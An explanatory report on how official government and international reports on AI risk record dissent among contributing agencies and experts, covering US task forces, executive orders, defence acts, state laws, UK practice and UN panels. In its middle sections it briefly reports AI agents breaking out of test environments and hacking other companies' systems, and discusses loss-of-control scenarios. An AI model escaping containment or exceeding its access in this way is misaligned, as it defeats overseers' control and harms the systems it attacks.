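# Dissenting expert views in official government reports on AI risk

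## What is a dissenting view in an official report, and where does it arise?

Governments publish reports on AI risks to give ministers, legislators and the public a common account of what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. Several agencies or experts usually write such a report together, and they don't always agree. A dissenting view is one of these contributors' disagreement with text that the others are ready to sign.

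In a hypothetical case, two agencies test the same AI model for its ability to break into a computer network. One finds that the model can plan and carry out the attack with little help, and the other finds that it can't. They must give the head of government a single report in a month. They could print one result and drop the other, write something vague enough to cover both, or print one result as the finding and the other beside it, saying who holds it and why. Only the third option would show readers that the agencies disagreed, and about what.

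A dissent is a recorded disagreement by an agency or expert with a finding, a method or a confidence level in a report to which they contributed. The term excludes criticism from outsiders after publication and objections by contributors that nobody recorded. A minority opinion is a dissent in which the dissenter writes out the reasons and the publisher prints them with the majority's text. A consensus report gives one agreed text and does not attribute views to individual contributors. A confidence level is a label, such as low, moderate or high, for how well supported a judgement is. It is separate from how likely the event is, so an agency can hold with high confidence that an attack is unlikely. Clearance is the review of a draft by other agencies, or by the head of government's office, before anyone may release it.

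The reports deal mostly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few public bodies, called safety agencies here, test or assess these systems. They include the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, the European Commission's AI Office and the United States' Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department. CAISSI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). CAISSI can hardly disagree with anyone in public, because it has also stopped publishing its research, according to the same article.

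### Four kinds of disagreement

If the two agencies compare findings, they may disagree about the facts, with one thinking that the model can write working attack code and the other that the code fails. They may disagree about test method, because one gave the model tools and a hundred attempts and the other considers that many attempts unrealistic. They may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so that both accept that the model succeeds one time in twenty but only one would let the developer release it. Or they may disagree about wording, accepting the same result and remedy but differing on whether to call the danger significant or limited.

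It helps to know which of these is in play, because different disputes need different treatment. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, sort the premises behind opinions on AI risk into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. More data can clear up a difference over facts, a critical test can decide between causal beliefs, and translation can resolve a clash of definitions. More information does little for a conflict of values, which calls for negotiation. (Their scheme has no slot for test method, which matters little in a conversation and a great deal between two laboratories.)

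Three researchers used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, opposing speakers disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

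The study also found that speakers stated about 91% of their factual premises outright but left about 42% of their value premises and 40% of their definitions implicit. The speakers were podcast guests rather than officials working to a deadline, and language models did the classification, though two human coders checked a sample. Still, the pattern suggests that a dissent over acceptable risk may well look like a dissent over facts to anyone editing an official report, because neither side has said how much danger it would tolerate.

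Differences in familiarity with the subject may also contribute to disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that the respondents who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Knowing less may make people less concerned, or people who find the risk implausible may not bother to read about it. The finding doesn't justify dismissing a sceptic's dissent, but it is a good reason to ask for the sceptic's reasons in writing.

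### Who holds the pen

In October 2026 President Trump set up a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for the technology. It has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and what the federal government should do about them, according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, according to Hindustan Times's *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Their agencies are writing jointly, but each official speaks for an institution with its own staff, data and jurisdiction, and a superior can tell any of them to drop a point. The force reports directly to the president and his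 chief of staff.

Panels of independent experts work differently because their members speak for themselves. An outside expert who loses an argument can resign or publish the objection elsewhere far more easily than an agency can. The task force has decided to commission a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Members of such panels are not all equally independent, though. The Associated Press noted that David Sacks, the president's AI czar until earlier in 2026, now serves on the council.

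An auditor, who checks a company's systems or safety practices from outside, often signs alone and has no co-author to disagree with. Any disagreement is with the company, a second auditor, or an agency that repeats the work. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has suggested that auditors could report to corporate boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Under that arrangement, a dispute between an auditor and the government might never appear in a public document.

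### From mandate to summary

A report typically goes through a mandate, evidence gathering, drafting, negotiation, clearance and publication, and is then summarized for leaders. A dissent can be kept or lost at any of these stages.

The mandate determines who writes the report, what it covers, and when it is due. A mandatory reporting regime exists where a law, order or charter obliges a public body to produce the report, and its text may give dissenters a right to have their views printed. The strongest such right is inclusion by default, a rule that obliges the publisher to print a dissent unless a stated ground for leaving it out applies. A mandate can also exclude a disagreement by narrowing the report's subject. For example, the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, covers only risks that arise at the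 frontier of AI capabilities (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It leaves out the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental questions that the 2025 edition covered, so a contributor who thinks those are the main dangers has no finding to dissent from.

Authors next consider the evidence, and they can only argue over what they have seen. If one agency holds test results that it isn't allowed to share, its partners can't challenge them, and it can't use them to support its own dissent. The drafters then have to describe the disagreement. They often write "some experts believe, others think", which keeps the substance of the dispute but omits the names and, usually, how many people hold each view.

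During negotiation, contributors comment on the draft and someone decides what to change. For the 2026 report, the writers and Chair considered reviewers' feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate". The Chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had ultimate responsibility. If an objection is right and the drafters change the sentence, no dissent remains to record. But a tired objector can also give up a serious point in return for milder wording.

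Clearance involves people who did not do the work and who may care about more than its accuracy. Two former US officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, while others argue that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. The AP's account gives no example of an altered finding.

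A dissent that survives to publication can appear in the body of the text, a footnote or an annex. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim report that began the series, has a page near the end headed "Differing views", where members of the advisory panel who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted. Both entries are from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe. In the first, a dispute over wording, he objects that the tone is excessively negative and could leave policymakers with the impression that the outlook is bleak whatever anyone does. In the second, he asks that future editions cover effects on education, the information ecosystem and democratic processes, and calls the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

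The last stage is the summary, which is all that many leaders will read. The 2026 report's chapter on loss of control (scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no feasible way of regaining it) states that experts disagree about how likely and how severe such an outcome is. The executive summary describes the scenario and adds that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas. It omits the disagreement, though it includes one among economists over jobs. The 2024 summary did mention the disagreement over loss of control, so the subject can fit into a summary.

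### What AI experts officially disagree on

The interim report of May 2024 set the pattern. Its 75 contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* focused on that admission and picked out mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control. Yet neither of the two signed entries under "Differing views" takes a side on any of these. A report can describe a disagreement in the field at length without any contributor dissenting from the description. A policymaker can learn from a described disagreement that the science is open, and from a dissent that someone who helped write the report thinks its text is wrong.

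By February 2026 the list of open questions had become more specific. Bengio and colleagues set out these disputes, along with what they treat as settled nearby:

| Question | Where experts part | Common ground |
|---|---|---|
| Can gains in the efficiency of algorithms continue, especially after 2030? | Whether energy limits and scarce high-quality data will force developers to change their approach | Growth in computing power, data and algorithms is technically feasible until about 2030 |
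| Will skill in mathematics and programming carry over to other fields? | Most evidence comes from those two fields; experts also differ on the extent and timing of advances in specialised domains | Models have advanced rapidly in mathematics |
| How unpredictable are sudden jumps in ability? | Whether new forecasting methods can anticipate them | Some abilities have appeared abruptly |
| Will AI that does AI research speed up progress dramatically? | Median chance of six years' progress in two: 20% among AI forecasting experts, 8% among skilled generalist forecasters | The evidence so far is mixed |
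| Will organisations quickly put new capabilities to use? | Visible productivity gains will speed adoption, or institutions will need years regardless | Adoption varies widely by sector |
| How likely and how severe is loss of control? | Some find even human extinction plausible; others expect that the capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the danger | Current systems lack the capabilities |
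| How far will AI cut jobs and wages? | New work will offset the losses, or AI that outdoes people at nearly all tasks will push both down | National studies in the US and Denmark found no effect on overall employment; other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed jobs |

Nearly every row is a forecast or a claim about causes, which fits what Koçak and colleagues found among podcast guests. No row concerns how much risk is acceptable. That is partly by design, since the report makes no policy recommendations and its writers never have to say whether a given danger is tolerable. It is harder for agencies to avoid that question when their reports inform a decision.

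Some disputes have narrowed since 2024, when some experts thought AI progress was by far most likely to slow. By 2026 most expected continued improvement and disagreed about how fast it would be. On hacking, Bengio had reported no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. The 2026 report described a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and it treated criminal use as established. It was still unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. On biological weapons, early studies had found no clear evidence that AI helped people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. Experts and companies had come to take that possibility seriously, but had not established that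 AI gives such help.

The points on which experts agree also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025. In 2026, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems. Those incidents do not meet the 2026 report's definition of loss of control, but they bear directly on a judgement that both editions present as agreed, that current systems lack the capabilities to pose that risk.

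## What do the laws and orders that require AI risk reports say about disagreement?

The law, order or charter behind a report determines whether a contributor's objection has any right to appear in it. For example, an official may think that the AI break-ins of 2026 have made an agreed sentence about loss of control out of date, while the co-authors want to keep it. American texts usually give exact deadlines and recipients but contain little about disagreement. There is no clause on dissent in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, in the section of the latest defence act that requires a report on advanced AI, or in the frontier AI laws of California and New York.

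When a law or order doesn't mention dissent, whoever signs the report can still print an objection, and a sensible chair may well want to. But the objector has to ask for this as a favour, sometimes from a superior and sometimes from the person whose finding they dispute. So it matters who signs each report and who can overrule the signer.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The force's charter requires it to write a report, so this is a mandatory reporting regime, though a weak one. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the body has no statutory authority and no budget. Congress set no terms for the report, and the White House can change its own. The charter already allows the work to run past 120 days or pass to a government agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the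 Wall Street Journal's account of the document. Counting from the president's announcement on 4 October 2026, the 120 days end on 1 February 2027.

The report has to outline AI's risks and opportunities and determine what the federal government is responsible for, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It therefore has to address how much danger is tolerable, which the *International AI Safety Report* leaves aside, and who should pay to reduce that danger.

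However, the charter limits the room for disagreement. It asks for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", and officials told the Journal that the force would defer to industry as the main manager of risks. A member who believes that only a new law would work, or that companies can't police themselves, would be disagreeing with the assignment as well as the draft. According to Stan, an order of 29 September also tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and not to acknowledge the older term. A member who thinks the new term exaggerates what present systems can do must still use it.

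The members of this group are likely to have real disagreements. They include Clayton, his three vice chairs, the vice president, the defence secretary and the Treasury secretary. One vice chair, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, has opened an investigation into AI agents that broke out of test environments, and OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit research group, are under scrutiny, as Stan reported. Ferguson could end up with evidence he isn't free to show his colleagues, and he could come to trust what the companies report about themselves less than his colleagues do.

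Published accounts of the charter describe no vote, no signatures by members and no procedure for a member who disagrees, and they don't specify whether the report will be public. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Wiles is also on the Journal's list of members, so she can help write a report that she later receives. If Ferguson objected to a passage, Clayton would presumably decide first, and Wiles and the president could overrule them both. The intelligence community, which Clayton also heads, has a rule for printing dissent in its joint estimates, but the force's report isn't an intelligence estimate, and the accounts of the charter don't mention a similar rule.

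The task force was still working on other matters when it met on 12 November. Members discussed how to get banks, energy suppliers and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. They also heard about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The task force's own report does not seem to have appeared by the start of December.

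### The president's science council and the Federal Advisory Committee Act

The force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology (PCAST) for its risk report; no statute requires it. According to NDTV, the report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, "model control and accountability" and other concerns. NDTV's account of the White House statement gives no deadline, and there is no sign that this report has appeared either.

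The council can have up to 24 members from universities, industry and government. Its co-chairs under the founding order are Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and David Sacks, MeriTalk reported when the president created it. Sacks is also one of two outside participants in the force, with the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, so he helps run the body writing the report and takes part in the body that ordered it.

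Unlike the force, PCAST falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed in 1972 to control the many panels through which outsiders advise the executive branch. A committee under the Act needs a charter and members whose points of view are fairly balanced. Whoever creates it must guard against improper influence by the appointing authority or by special interests. Meetings are normally announced in advance and open to the public, who may file statements. The committee can close a meeting for a few reasons, such as to discuss classified material. It must keep detailed minutes of what its members discussed and concluded, and let the public inspect its reports, drafts and working papers, subject to the exemptions in freedom of information law.

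A federal official usually handles these duties. Under the charter of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, for example, a designated federal officer keeps information on the panel's activities and provides it to the public as applicable.

None of this gives a member the right to a minority opinion. Suppose a biologist on the council thinks the chapter on biosecurity understates the danger. The balance requirement may help explain why the biologist has a seat, although judges have disagreed about whether a court can enforce it. If the biologist objects at an open meeting, the minutes should reflect the discussion, and a reporter may be listening. But the council can approve the chapter over the objection and send the president a report that doesn't mention it, so a reader of the report would have to know that the minutes exist and look for them.

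Much of the arguing may also happen out of public view. The rules under the Act let small working groups gather information and draft papers in private, as long as they report to the full committee and not directly to the government. The biologist may therefore have conceded before the council meets in public.

PCAST's earlier report on AI is an example of the last stage. Under President Biden, the council met by livestream on 23 April 2024 for "discussion and consideration for approval" of a report on using AI in scientific research, according to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024). The members discussed it for nearly an hour before approving it unanimously, as FedScoop reported in *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI*. The vote shows that nobody opposed the final text, but not whether anyone had been overruled on an earlier draft. Agreement was also easier because the report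 dealt largely with how AI could help scientists. A report on the risks of AI gives both members with ties to the industry and their critics more to object to.

The Act also requires the president or a delegate to tell Congress, within a year of receiving a public report from a presidential advisory committee, what the administration will do about the report's recommendations or why it will do nothing. This duty does not cover a recommendation that a member made at a meeting but the committee left out of the report.

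It is less clear whether the Act covers the force itself. The Act exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, but Sacks and Rice are outsiders. In a 2005 case about an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, the federal appeals court in Washington held that outsiders who join a group's meetings don't bring it under the Act unless they have a vote or, where the group works by consensus, a veto. No published account describes Sacks or Rice as having either. If they have neither, the force can meet in private and withhold its minutes and drafts, and the public would learn of a disagreement among its members only if someone leaked it.

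### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It concerns tests more than reports, but US agencies are most likely to reach different results about the same model in those tests. Section 3 directs the Treasury, the Defense Department through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

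The Director of the NSA alone makes the decision on that threshold, but must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the Director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre CAISI, is involved only through its standards institute, NIST, one of the offices that the three departments consult about the section as a whole.

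CISA worries mainly about hospitals, utilities and local governments with weak defences, while the NSA spends much of its time on well-defended foreign targets. The two could easily set different thresholds from the same results. CISA might want to include any model that can take over a poorly maintained hospital network, while the NSA might reserve the label for models that can get into hardened systems. Under the order, the Director of the NSA would listen to CISA's view and then decide. The order doesn't require the Director to record CISA's objection or respond to it.

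The order doesn't require a report to Congress or the public, and the benchmarking is classified. The agencies may share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could see an assessment of its own model that most members of Congress never see. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable in court, so an agency or a company that thinks the consultation was a sham can't sue over it.

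Formally, the decision has limited consequences. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order cannot be read as requiring a licence. The consequences can be greater in practice, since the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

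The same analysis, written for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as benchmarking. The analysis lists the NSA first for the benchmarks and the Treasury first for the voluntary framework, though the order gives both jobs to the same three departments. Both jobs were due by 1 August 2026. A presidential memorandum of 5 June involves more bodies, directing the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of AI, possibly including joint tests.

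Having a single decider can be justified because a threshold needs a yes or a no, and an agency that has a model for 30 days can't spend most of that time negotiating. The Director of the NSA could still attach a page with CISA's reasons for disagreeing without slowing the decision. The order neither calls for such a page nor prohibits it.

### The defence authorisation acts

Congress passes a national defence authorisation act (NDAA) every year and often uses it to demand reports from the Pentagon. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, sets up a committee that must study where AI is heading, including towards artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The committee must also consider what adversaries may do with AI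 and how people could override it on the battlefield.

The committee's members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, three under secretaries, the comptroller and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, and the secretary may add others. The committee must meet at least once every three months. Its co-chairs are the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but the Deputy Secretary alone must submit the report to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the Deputy Secretary must publish the unclassified part.

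That provides for more openness than the other federal regimes do, but Congress asked only for "the findings of the Steering Committee", which suggests it expected a single set. The section has no voting rule, no requirement that members sign and no provision for separate views. If the Navy expected much faster progress than the Air Force, the Deputy Secretary could average the two, pick one or report both. The section doesn't provide for a separate report from the other co-chair either. The Deputy Secretary could also include a dissent but put it in the classified annex, which Congress would see and the public wouldn't.

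The Senate Armed Services Committee routinely asks senior military nominees to promise that they will give their personal views when asked, even if those differ from the administration's. A senator who suspects that the steering committee was divided can also ask the officers at a hearing. This works only if the senator knows what to ask, which a dissent in the report would have shown. The steering committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027, and the section requires only one report, so there may be no later edition to correct the first if a dissenting member turns out to be right.

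The act for fiscal year 2027 may add new duties. Negotiators were still working on a final version in late November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. The AI debate around the act was largely about chip exports to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Bills before Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a regular federal report based on tests. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme offering standardised and classified tests of how likely AI systems are to cause incidents, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of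 2025* (2025). The Energy Department would send Congress a detailed recommendation each year for federal oversight of advanced AI, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025). The bill provides no new money for this. The *Review* also expects the duty to give the department information, which carries penalties for refusal, to grow into active regulation.

One department would make the recommendation, so no co-author could dissent. Disagreement would more likely arise between the Energy Department's tests and the NSA's, and both sets would be classified. Neither summary of the bill mentions a duty to compare them or to tell Congress if they conflict. A draft from Sen. Blackburn's office includes a similar evaluation programme, so the idea has support beyond its two original sponsors.

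The FRONTIER Act instead puts the main reporting duties on companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Large developers would publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and undergo an independent compliance audit every year, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill requires publication of a redacted audit report, which would also go to a federal under secretary, the Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that opt in. The redactions could hide a disagreement between an auditor and a company over a sensitive finding.

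The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey. A secretary who received two conflicting assessments would have to choose between them, probably quickly.

Neither bill had become law by December 2026, and unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only state AI laws that are less strict. More proposals are coming, with Democrats about to control both chambers. The ones Crowell & Moring describe would mostly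 require companies to report incidents, accept audits or keep a way to shut their systems down, which would give agencies far more evidence and therefore more to disagree about.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce one on warnings from employees of AI companies. Both reports go to the legislature and the governor, with the information anonymised and aggregated. By the same date, the Department of Technology must begin making yearly recommendations on whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model.

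These reports have single authors, and SB 53 has no provision for dissent in any of them. The anonymity serves a good purpose, since it protects employees who might lose their jobs and companies that might otherwise hide incidents. It also flattens disagreement. If a company described an incident as a harmless test failure and one of its engineers warned the Attorney General that it was a near miss, the two accounts would go into separate reports as part of separate totals. A legislator could read both reports without realising that they concerned the same event. (The engineer's warning isn't a dissent in the sense used here, because the engineer didn't help to write the state's report.)

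The Department of Technology's task is closer to an expert judgement. The department must take account of input from academics, industry, the open-source community and other public bodies, but it doesn't have to publish a reply to those who disagree. The definition of a frontier model matters a good deal to developers because changing it can bring a company under the law or exempt it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul give oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will assess large developers and issue annual reports. The Act has no procedure for dissent by the office's staff, so the head of the office and the department's leadership will decide what the report contains. New York and California will soon be assessing many of the same companies. If they reach different conclusions, the disagreement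 will be public, but readers will have to compare the two reports to find it.

### The United Kingdom

No UK law requires the AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded AI safety agencies, to report on the risks of frontier AI. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no founding statute. It voluntarily published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Its leadership and the department can decide what to publish, when to publish it, and whether to mention any disagreement among the institute's researchers.

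In the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Parliament gave the government nine months to report on how AI developers use copyright works. It has passed no similar requirement for loss of control or cyberattacks.

The British government has a written standard on disagreement, the Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils. It makes the chair responsible for exploring any significant difference of opinion among the members and, if they can't reconcile it, for ensuring that the committee's report reflects it accurately. That goes further than anything in the American texts on AI. However, the code covers committees of outside experts, and the institute is an arm of a government department, staffed by the department's employees. Ministers could apply the same standard to the institute's reports without a new law, by telling it to follow the code.

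### The regimes compared

The two bills in the table are not law. The dates for the Super Intelligence Force are based on the assumption that its 120 days began with the president's announcement.

| Regime | Who writes or decides | For whom, and by when | Public? | If contributors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Task force under the Director of National Intelligence | President and chief of staff; about 1 February 2027, with extension possible | Not stated | No known rule; the chair decides, then the White House |
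| PCAST's risk report | Council of up to 24 advisers | Super Intelligence Force; no known deadline | Meetings and papers normally open | No right to a printed dissent; minutes should cover objections raised in meetings |
| Executive Order 14409 | Director of the NSA, after consultation | No report required; benchmarks due 1 August 2026 | No, classified | No clause; the Director decides |
| Defence act for 2026, section 1535 | Deputy Secretary of Defense, on a committee's findings | Congressional defence committees; 31 January 2027 | Yes, except a classified annex | No clause; the Deputy Secretary decides |
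| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Congress; every year | Tests classified; no known rule for the recommendation | No known rule; the department decides |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Independent auditor of each large developer | Federal officials and participating states; every year | Redacted version | No known rule for disputes between auditor and company |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, Attorney General and Department of Technology, separately | Legislature, and for two of the reports the governor; every year from January 2027 | Incidents and warnings only as anonymised totals | No clause; each office decides |
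| New York's RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every year, under a law in force from January 2027 | Yes | No clause; the office and its department decide |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, by choice | No duty and no deadline | When the institute publishes | No statutory rule; the institute and its department decide |

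## How do the official expert panels on AI record disagreement?

Outside experts speak for themselves, so a panel of them should find it easier to record disagreement than a group of government agencies. Three official panels now report or advise on frontier AI. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, another works under the United Nations, and the third helps the European Commission enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. All three have written rules or statements relevant to disagreement, but the clearest protection goes to government nominees rather than the scientists who do the writing.

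### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published that February under the report's original name, sets out the rules for this series in 33 short paragraphs. Under paragraph 8, the writers should state clearly where experts agree, identify the points on which the wider field is divided, explain the reasons for the division, and describe both sides fairly. A bare sentence such as "experts disagree about loss of control" wouldn't satisfy the duty to give reasons, because a policymaker needs to know whether the two camps expect different capabilities or just trust monitoring to different degrees. The 2026 edition gives reasons of this kind for both sides.

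The rules have a separate procedure from paragraph 8 for a contributor who thinks the report has described the debate wrongly. It involves the Chair, who has the final say over the report's scope, writers and wording (paragraph 17), and an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by the countries at the Bletchley summit and by the UN. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The Chair and the secretariat must try to bring its members to agreement, and if they still disagree after the meetings, the Chair decides (paragraph 32).

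Under paragraph 33, the panel receives a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have the differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Suppose a nominee thinks a sentence in the draft overstates the danger of biological weapons. She says so at a panel meeting, but the others disagree and the Chair keeps the sentence. If it is still in the near-final version, she can ask for a footnote. The Chair's decision about the main text doesn't determine whether her objection appears in the report.

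This is a strong form of inclusion by default, since the paragraph lists no ground on which the Chair could refuse. SB 53, the defence act and Executive Order 14409 contain nothing comparable. But paragraph 33 provides only for the view to be "noted", without specifying who writes the note or whether it includes a name or reasons. An editor could reduce a page of argument to "one panel member disagreed" and still comply.

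At least one edition, the interim report of May 2024, used the procedure. It included two full minority opinions from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, with his name and his reasons.

Paragraph 33 offers footnotes only to members of the advisory panel. Writers are named in the report and receive "shared credit" for it. The writing group for the 2026 edition included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who has argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. One of the senior advisers was Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Under the 2024 rules, neither would have been entitled to a footnote if he objected to a sentence in the report, but Ireland's nominee to the panel would have been.

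There is some logic to this, because writers can shape the text from the start, while a nominee who sees it only at intervals has less influence. Governments also back the series, and a footnote lets a nominee stay involved without being able to change the findings. But the writers have usually read the evidence most closely, so a careful reader may most want to see their objections. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition instead has a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or the governments that supported it. This protects a writer's reputation, but readers can't learn from it who disagreed with what.

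It is also unclear whether the footnote offer still applied in 2026. Paragraphs 14 and 15 apply the procedures to the interim report and the full report of January 2025, and call for a review and update before any later edition. In July 2025, while the second report was in preparation, officials updated the web page that hosts the procedures, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The page still presents the same procedures and still describes dissenting views as something the report can note. The only change in its update log is a new list of panel members.

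The 2026 edition describes a different process from the one in the 2024 rules. According to Bengio and colleagues, the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writing team, led by the Chair, jointly had full discretion over the content. That section doesn't mention an offer to note differing views, and the table of contents lists no appendix for them. A nominee who wanted a footnote in 2026 could have cited a government web page, but no rule that clearly covered that edition.

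Even a firm right to a footnote helps only governments that take part. The 2026 edition does not name the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based, among the countries that nominated someone to the advisory panel. An American official who thinks the report too gloomy can criticise it only from outside.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from around the world and serve in their personal capacities. Its co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Its first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared in July.

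The report's introduction describes the panel's mandate as being "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements". On the same page, a disclaimer describes the content as a "broad consensus" among the members and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings. (The panel presumably meant "unanimous".)

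The two statements don't strictly conflict, because a panel can document disagreements in the field and still agree on how to describe them. But the disclaimer expresses a reservation about the whole report without identifying any part in dispute. It would be equally accurate if one member objected to a single word or if a third of the members rejected the findings on jobs. Readers can't tell which is closer to the truth because "broad" has no number attached.

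The three-page executive summary doesn't mention any disagreement among experts, on the panel or elsewhere. On the most disputed subject, it states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Because of the word "may", an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand can sign that statement, and so can one who puts it at one in three. Five months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* had at least described this disagreement in its chapter on loss of control.

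The UN report has a useful section on gaps in the evidence, but a gap isn't the same as a disagreement. Where there is a gap, nobody knows the answer, whereas experts who disagree have often drawn different conclusions from the same studies. A minister might respond to a gap by paying for research, but might do better to respond to a disagreement by asking both sides what would change their minds.

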